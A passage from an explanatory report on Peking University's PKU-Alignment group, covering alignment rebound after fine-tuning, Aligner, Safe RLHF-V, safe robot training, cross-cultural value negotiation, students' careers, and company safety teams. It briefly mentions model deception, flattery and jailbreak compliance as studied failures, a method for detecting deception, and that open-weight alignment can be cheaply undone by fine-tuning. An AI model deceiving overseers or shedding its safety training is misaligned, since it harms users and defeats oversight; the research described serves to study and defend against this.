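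The spring analogy also doesn't fit rebound well. A larger alignment dataset should act like a stiffer spring and stretch less, but the scores of models trained on more alignment data fell faster. Ji and colleagues argue that these models had moved further from their pretrained behavior and so were pulled back more strongly. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

Other explanations for fragile alignment don't depend on dataset size. Ji and colleagues cite two. Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and Wei and colleagues traced safety behavior to particular regions of a network. If either is right, a small change in the wrong place could undo the training whatever the size of the datasets. Ji and colleagues' experiments don't rule this out. They are good evidence that rebound happens in the models tested, but much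 weaker evidence that compression explains it. They also don't show how far rebound extends to current commercial models, which get much longer and more varied training after pretraining.

The finding matters most for models with downloadable weights, because anyone can fine-tune them and the original developer can't intervene. Ji and colleagues warn that cheaper ways of reversing alignment would help attackers more than defenders. As one defence, they suggest removing harmful material from the pretraining data so that the model has less bad behaviour to return to, though they consider this expensive.

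### Aligner

Another option is to leave the original model alone and correct what it writes. In *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), presented at NeurIPS 2024, a small second model reads a question and the first model's answer, then writes a better answer. The researchers collected answers to about 27,000 questions from several open models. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest. Given a question $x$, an original answer $y_o$ and a correction $y_c$, the small model $\mu_\phi$ learns by reducing

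$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_o,x)\right].$$

This is ordinary supervised training, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. Before learning to correct answers, the model practises copying them unchanged, which teaches it to leave good ones alone. Because it needs only the text of an answer, a single trained Aligner can work with any chatbot, including commercial ones whose weights are secret. Ji and colleagues estimate that RLHF on a 70-billion-parameter model takes 22.5 times the training resources of their seven-billion-parameter Aligner.

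They tested that Aligner on 11 models. On two sets of safety questions, it improved helpfulness by an average of 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8%. The helpfulness figure in the abstract is much larger, at 68.9%, and matches the average of two different tests, one of empathy and one of reasoning. The 21.9% figure is fairer for judging Aligner as a safety method.

Aligner's gains varied between models. Harmlessness on the two safety sets improved by 47.0% and 70.7% for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, but by 2.4% and 4.1% for Llama2-70B-Chat, which had. Llama2-70B-Chat's helpfulness also fell by 6.6% on one of those sets. Asking GPT-4 to criticise and revise its own answers raised helpfulness more than Aligner did (26.6% against 17.5%), but raised harmlessness less (15.3% against 26.9%).

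Aligner doesn't have to overwrite the first model's pretraining, but it doesn't solve the problem of open weights, since anyone who runs the first model can leave out the corrector. Running a second model also adds compute and delay to every answer. *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects answers one sentence at a time, so the first model continues from corrected text.

### Images and robots

In 2025 the group extended its constrained training to prompts that combine text and images. A question that looks harmless alone can become dangerous next to a particular picture. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced BeaverTails-V, a dataset in which the images affect how safely a model answers. Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers to 3.6% of the prompts with the text alone and 27.6% with the images added.

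The method, which the group presented at NeurIPS 2025, keeps the separate reward and cost models of Safe RLHF. Harm was harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model agreed with the labels 82.2% of the time and the cost model only 54.5%, barely better than guessing. With 30,000, they reached 86.3% and 80.4%.

Training was also unstable. The Lagrange multiplier could climb so high that the model stopped producing sensible answers, so the researchers put a ceiling on it:

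$$\lambda\leftarrow \text{the value of }\lambda+\alpha\,(\bar C-b)\text{, kept between }0\text{ and }\nu_{\max}.$$

Here $\bar C$ is the average cost, $b$ the limit, $\alpha$ the step size and $\nu_{\max}$ the ceiling.

One experiment tested whether the multiplier, $\lambda$, still needed to change during training. The researchers trained Qwen2-VL-7B from several starting values of $\lambda$, once with the value fixed and once with it free to change, and used GPT-4o to compare the answers with those of the untrained model. When $\lambda$ was fixed, the results depended heavily on the starting value, and extreme values produced gibberish. When it could change, the trained model won about 70% of comparisons for both helpfulness and safety, whatever the starting value. During training, $\lambda$ quickly hit its ceiling while the model was still unsafe, then swung up and down as the cost hovered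 near the limit, and finally fell to zero, as it should. This experiment is better evidence for an adjustable penalty than the 2023 test, which compared Safe RLHF with only seven fixed weights.

Balancing helpfulness and safety still means giving up some safety. When the researchers trained another model, Llava-1.5-7B, for safety alone, it won 95.7% of the safety comparisons on BeaverTails-V. The version trained with Safe RLHF-V won 57.9% of the safety comparisons and 77.0% of the helpfulness comparisons. A developer who cares mainly about preventing harm might reasonably prefer the model trained for safety alone.

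The group returned to robotics with SafeVLA, also at NeurIPS 2025. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and produce a robot's movements. SafeVLA trains these models with safety constraints, much as the group's earliest software trained simulated robots, but the robot follows instructions in ordinary language.

*VLSA* (2025) also revives the old objection to average costs, pointing out that such training treats safety as a soft objective and enforces no physical boundary while the robot is moving. It proposes a separate layer that enforces explicit limits and needs no retraining. *SafeDojo* (2026) adds a video world model that predicts the future safety costs of the robot's actions, so that training can account for dangers before they occur. *ShieldVLA* (2026) learns which situations are still safe, pursues the task only inside them and otherwise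 concentrates on recovery. Across five benchmarks, it cut the total safety cost by an average of 57% and raised the task success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA. Improvement on both measures suggests that SafeVLA's remaining accidents were not simply an unavoidable result of completing its tasks.

### Negotiation between cultures

All these methods need someone to judge what is good or harmful, and people in different countries disagree. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat this disagreement as a game in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, an ACL 2026 paper first released in June 2025. They began by fine-tuning a separate model for each of eight countries: China, Denmark, Iraq, Mexico, Russia, Spain, Thailand and the United States. They turned answers from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, into about 150,000 questions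 and answers. If 30% of a country's respondents chose an option, about 30% of the examples for that question expressed it.

Two of these models then negotiate over a disputed question. Each starts with a few guidelines that express its culture's core values, and gives each guideline a weight. A proposal scores well if it stays close to the model's original position (consistency), comes close to the other side's guidelines (acceptance) and doesn't repeat earlier proposals (novelty). The three criteria count in the ratio 5:5:2. Software measures closeness by comparing the meaning of sentences.

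The negotiation follows an algorithm called policy-space response oracles. It first finds a Nash equilibrium for the guidelines proposed so far, which is a pair of weightings where neither model can do better by changing only its own. Each model then writes new guidelines and keeps the one that would score best against the other model's current weights. The algorithm adds these guidelines, finds a new equilibrium, and repeats the process until neither model can find a better proposal. This avoids searching through every possible argument. In one example, two models with different priorities both settled on respect for sovereignty as their main value, with weights of 0.62 and 0.61, and kept human rights as a secondary one.

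Zhang and colleagues drew on 457 disputed questions and tested seven pairs of countries. They compared their method, negotiation, with ordinary debate and with "consultancy", in which each model revises its answer once to take account of the other culture. The first measure, acceptance, is how far the two models close the gap in how surprising each one's answers are to the other. Negotiation scored 83.9%, debate 41.0% and consultancy 38.9%. (The published formula divides the final gap by the original one, which would make lower scores better, so the results presumably show the reduction.) The second measure is the share of ten basic values on which a model keeps its original position. Negotiation scored 56.4%, and both alternatives scored about 50%.

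When the American and Thai models debated, the outcome tended to drift towards the American position, while negotiation ended nearer the middle. Zhang and colleagues blame the drift on the Western bias that models pick up in pretraining. This is close to what elasticity would predict, but they didn't test the connection.

Their claim that the method guarantees fairness is too strong. A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, and some equilibria heavily favor one side. The balanced results came from the experiments and from giving both sides the same scoring rule. Both measures are automatic, so they measure what the country models accept, which may differ from what people in Iraq or Denmark would accept. The method handles only two parties at a time, and the researchers lacked the computing budget to test the other 21 pairs.

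The paper draws on multi-agent reinforcement learning, which Yang worked on before alignment. Policy-space response oracles came out of that field in 2017, and Yang co-wrote a 2021 paper on how agents in competitive games can keep finding new strategies. In the cross-cultural work, the strategies are statements of value, and the players look for terms both can accept.

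## Students, careers and comparison with company safety teams, 2021 to 2026

Yang also recruited Chen Boyuan, one of the group's best-known students, through his teaching on multi-agent systems. In his first year at Peking University, Chen sat in on a course that Yang taught to senior undergraduates and graduate students. Yang noticed how unusually young he looked, talked to him after class and invited him to join the laboratory. Meng (孟, 2026) tells this story in *从北大35号楼走出的“破风者”*, a profile of Chen for the newspaper China Science Daily.

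### The Tong class and the laboratory

Chen belonged to the 2022 intake of the Tong ("general") class, an experimental undergraduate class in general AI that Peking and Tsinghua universities began in 2021. Zhu Songchun, who founded the class, also co-wrote the group's alignment survey. Yang helped to set up the class and was head teacher for Chen's year, so he knew these students long before most undergraduates start looking for a supervisor.

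Tong students can start laboratory work in the second term of their first year or the first term of their second. Yang told Meng this is because AI draws on so many subjects that students can't take 100 courses first and have to learn much of it while doing research. Chen may have started earlier, since his mid-2025 CV lists his work in the laboratory as beginning in 2022.

Yang's laboratory has no attendance checks, performance targets or whole-group meetings, but he holds frequent one-to-one discussions instead. Meng writes that the laboratory regularly leads the university in machine-learning and AI papers, but gives no figures. Even if that is right, it is hard to attribute this to the management style, because students who choose an experimental AI class and seek out a professor in their first year are unusual. The arrangement probably suits people who already know what they want to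 ask. There is no comparable account from a student who needed more structure.

Chen's first paper was BeaverTails, on which he was seventh of ten authors. The group released the alignment survey in October 2023, early in Chen's second year, and his CV lists him as one of four equal lead contributors. That year he also won a youth grant from the Beijing Natural Science Foundation for a project on "residual alignment", the idea behind Aligner. He and Ji Jiaming, a doctoral student who entered in 2023, were joint first authors on Aligner. They were also two of the four joint first authors on the elasticity paper, which won its award at the end of Chen's third year.

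The elasticity work had been stuck for some time when Chen suggested that a model's parameters might behave like a spring or a rubber band. He then found a physics student to discuss the idea with. This was easy at Yuanpei College, where the Tong class lives, because students of different subjects, such as computing and palaeontology, can share a room. The comparison fit the results only partly, but it gave the team something to test.

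By mid-2025, Chen's CV listed six papers as first or joint first author and more than 1,000 citations. He ranked seventh in his course, with a grade average of 3.71 out of 4. In an interview the following year, he said that most students around him were competing for grades when he joined the laboratory (Dong 董, 2026, *不设KPI、22岁北大元培学霸带队*).

### From alignment to world models

Late in his undergraduate years, Chen had doctoral offers from abroad, and several of his future business partners had job offers from large foreign companies. They chose to stay in China and start a company. In early 2026, Chen and Ji founded Physis, which builds world models. A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action, such as whether a cup will fall if a robot pushes it. Physis aims to build a single general model for robots, factory simulations and other physical tasks.

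Physis first raised more than $10 million from Hillhouse's venture arm and a fund with ties to Peking University. In June 2026 it announced a further round of more than $100 million, according to Shen's (沈, 2026) *逆矩阵完成超亿美元融资，押注通用世界基座模型*. Ant Group, which had earlier given Ji a scholarship, joined as a strategic investor. The round is roughly twenty times the total project funding that Peking University attributes to Yang. Huxiu's *这个00后凭什么拿到高瓴们的1亿美元* (2026) put the company's value at more than 5 billion yuan, or about $700 million.

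BAAI, where Yang also holds a post, incubated the company. On 16 April 2026, Chen also became head of BAAI's new centre for behavioral world models, reporting directly to the institute's president. He told Dong that he is pursuing the same goal in both jobs. His two posts give the young company unusual access to a large public institute, but make it harder to separate public research from a private product.

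Chen told Dong that people know him for alignment but wrongly assume he means teaching AI values. He divides the field into oversight, which he compares to fitting brakes on a racing car, and supervision, which means designing rewards and algorithms so that AI can do things people can't. He places his undergraduate research under supervision. His CV from a year earlier only partly supports this. It gives his focus as reinforcement learning and "the safety and value alignment of large models", and BeaverTails clearly belongs under oversight. The CV also lists research on supervising systems more capable than people, so his new account has some basis, but it also suits him as the founder of a company that sells capability.

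World models can help with safety. Chen points out that factories still keep robots behind fences because the robots can't foresee the results of their actions, and SafeDojo already uses a world model to predict how unsafe a robot's actions will be. But Physis's stated aim is general physical understanding, so in a count of alignment careers, moving to the company means leaving the field.

### Where the other authors went

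Tianyi Qiu co-led the writing of the survey and was a joint first author of the elasticity paper. According to Manifund's *Tianyi (Alex) Qiu*, he interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, where he worked on "progress alignment", which aims to stop AI from locking in today's moral views. Foresight Institute's *Tianyi Alex Qiu* lists him as an Anthropic AI Safety Fellow in London and a former member of the Peking University team. ML Anthology's *Qiu, Tianyi Alex* lists two papers from the 2026 ICLR conference, one on auditing commercial models from outside and one on training models to be truthful when their supervisors are weak.

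Juntao Dai, first author of Safe RLHF, was a researcher at BAAI's LLM Safety Center by April 2025, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Juntao DAI* (2025). The ACL Anthology's page *Juntao Dai* lists work on deception in language models, with a method that disturbs a model's input and compares how much its private reasoning and public answer change. A large mismatch is a sign of deception, and training penalises it.

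Jiayi Zhou, one of OmniSafe's lead authors, stayed at Peking University for a doctorate and was still working on AI safety in 2025–2026. Hantao Lou, fifth author of the survey, was a Tong class monitor and an undergraduate due to graduate in 2026. In summer 2024 he joined MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and worked remotely under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. According to MATS's page *Hantao Lou*, his project compared the interpretable features inside a model before and after fine-tuning to improve audits. Lou does not say on his own page where he will go after graduating.

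Of these six authors, Qiu, Dai and Zhou were credited with alignment work in or around 2026, Chen and Ji had founded Physis, and Lou's next step is unknown. Ji hasn't left the group completely, as he still co-authored its safety papers at ACL 2026, though some of that work may predate the company. These six are the people named most often on the group's famous papers, so three out of six is not a retention rate. At least ten other Peking University authors worked on the survey alone. Press profiles select even more heavily for success, because they leave out students who spent a year in the laboratory and left without a paper.

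### Two company teams

Until late 2026, students who wanted alignment jobs at Chinese AI companies had few obvious places to apply. Most Chinese developers kept this work inside their general security and compliance systems, according to Yang Liang's (杨亮, 2026) *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险*. In October, Seed, the AI unit of TikTok's owner ByteDance, set up a separate department named Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*, citing the newspaper The Paper, calls it the first at a Chinese frontier laboratory.

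Yan Lin leads the department and reports to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. Its staff come from Seed's Responsible AI team and partly from its Chat team, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). They will write rules for model behavior, test and train models, monitor risks, keep AI agents within their permissions, and guard against models helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Seed also advertised for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose and, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), promised them computing power comparable to that of the teams building its main models. All of this comes from an internal email and a recruitment post, which are evidence of Seed's intentions but not yet of what the department can do.

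Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has a much longer record. One of its recent studies matters to university groups because it used models of the same size as theirs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). The agents had to fix these problems in open models with two to seven billion parameters. Alpaca-7B, the model in the 2023 Safe RLHF experiment, would have been at the top of that range.

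For each problem, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more then proposed training methods, wrote the code and trained the model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents shared results and worked for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test data, and a separate evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability. The best method for each problem also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models.

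The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers paid the people $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference.

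The comparison favored the agents, as Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues acknowledge. The people got one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The check on general ability was also loose. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, but passed because the drops were within the test's margin of error. The result is still strong evidence that agents can search for fine-tuning methods far more cheaply than students can.

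### What is left for small-model research

University projects are most exposed to competition from AI agents when they develop a new training recipe to raise a small model's score on an existing test. Much of PKU-Alignment's work has been close to this, although Safe RLHF also introduced its own data and a new way of stating the problem. A student starting a similar project now should expect agents to produce a competitive recipe within days.

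Other parts of the work look safer, because the agents depended on them. They needed several good tests for each problem, because improvements from training against only one didn't carry over to new situations. People chose those tests and checked about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each test. The agents also relied on published research. On flattery, they closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score with a literature survey, and 20.7% in one run without it. The paper cites BeaverTails. This kind of automation therefore uses datasets, tests and explanations from universities, and the groups that make them may gain influence from it.

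Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues also left open whether the improvements survive extensive further training. The elasticity paper gives reasons to doubt it, and a university can test this on the same small models. The researchers have published their code. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 in model fees, plus the GPUs, survey and monitoring. Many laboratories could afford that, as long as a company keeps selling them access to the agents.

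### Access, openness and influence

Neither Peking University nor anyone else outside Anthropic could have done the second half of the Anthropic study, because it required an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that only Anthropic has. This version had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. An agent running on another model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 sets of training data on it. After training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

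PKU-Alignment works mainly with open models, and a shortage of computing power has limited some of its experiments, including the study of negotiation between cultures. But a university can gain access to data through partnerships that an AI company might find harder to arrange. According to Chen's CV, the group and its collaborators trained a two-billion-parameter model on 267,524 anonymised medical records for Med-Aligner, which corrects medical answers. Physicians checked the annotations.

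The university group has a better record on openness than the company teams. Because it released its data and trained models, Peng and colleagues could count the harmful answers that a Safe RLHF model still gave, and Pandit and colleagues could look for faults in the cost model. Their criticisms are among the most useful findings about the method. Outsiders can check Anthropic's small-model results in the same way, but have to take the Opus 4.8 results on trust. Seed says it will seek independent testing and work with universities. The value of this will depend on whether outsiders get the models themselves and can publish unfavorable results.

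A company team has far more direct influence over what people use than a university group does. Seed's department will train its company's own models, and its head reports to the person who runs the laboratory, but neither fact shows that the department could delay a release. Even in the Anthropic study, the cheap method was an experiment, and the released Opus 4.8 had the company's full alignment training.

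PKU-Alignment influences released models mostly through other people's use of its data and methods. The main exception is Yang's work with outside developers, in which students also took part. According to his CV, Chen played a "key role" in aligning, deploying and publishing HKGAI-v1, Hong Kong's first large language model. The CV also states that NIST, the American standards agency, adopted the survey's alignment cycle in a research programme. That would mean the group has also influenced how a government thinks about the problem, but a CV is weak evidence for this.

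### Choosing between them

Students face competing career incentives. Universities reward papers, and Chen's CV lists author positions, acceptance rates, citations and stars. This encourages students to finish and publish work, but it also favors quick improvements on familiar tests, which agents now produce easily. Founding a company also carries prestige. Yang told Meng that research and business don't conflict and that he wants to train "technical leaders". Yang is also chief scientist of a joint laboratory with PsiBot, a robotics company.

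In a company, safety work has to matter to the business. In its recruitment post, Seed described alignment as a core capability that will decide whether models can be deployed at scale. That is a good argument for getting money and computers, but it is strongest for failures that customers notice and weaker for rare disasters or findings that would delay a profitable model. A researcher who cares most about the last two should ask, before joining, who can stop a release and whether staff can publish results that embarrass the company.

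The best argument for starting at a university like Peking is that a first-year student can do real research, put their name on it and let anyone check it. Starting there doesn't rule out working with companies later. Qiu went on to an Anthropic fellowship, and Lou worked with an Anthropic researcher while still an undergraduate in Beijing. The August study's first author also came through Anthropic's fellowship programme, and its second author was at Berkeley. The strongest argument for a company is that some questions require unreleased models, long training runs or a say in what gets released, and students with such questions will eventually have to work in or with a company.

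Chen's career shows what a student in Yang's laboratory can achieve, but it is little evidence of how likely that is. A student considering the laboratory would learn more from current members who haven't won awards, especially about how often they actually get a one-to-one meeting and what happens when a project stalls.
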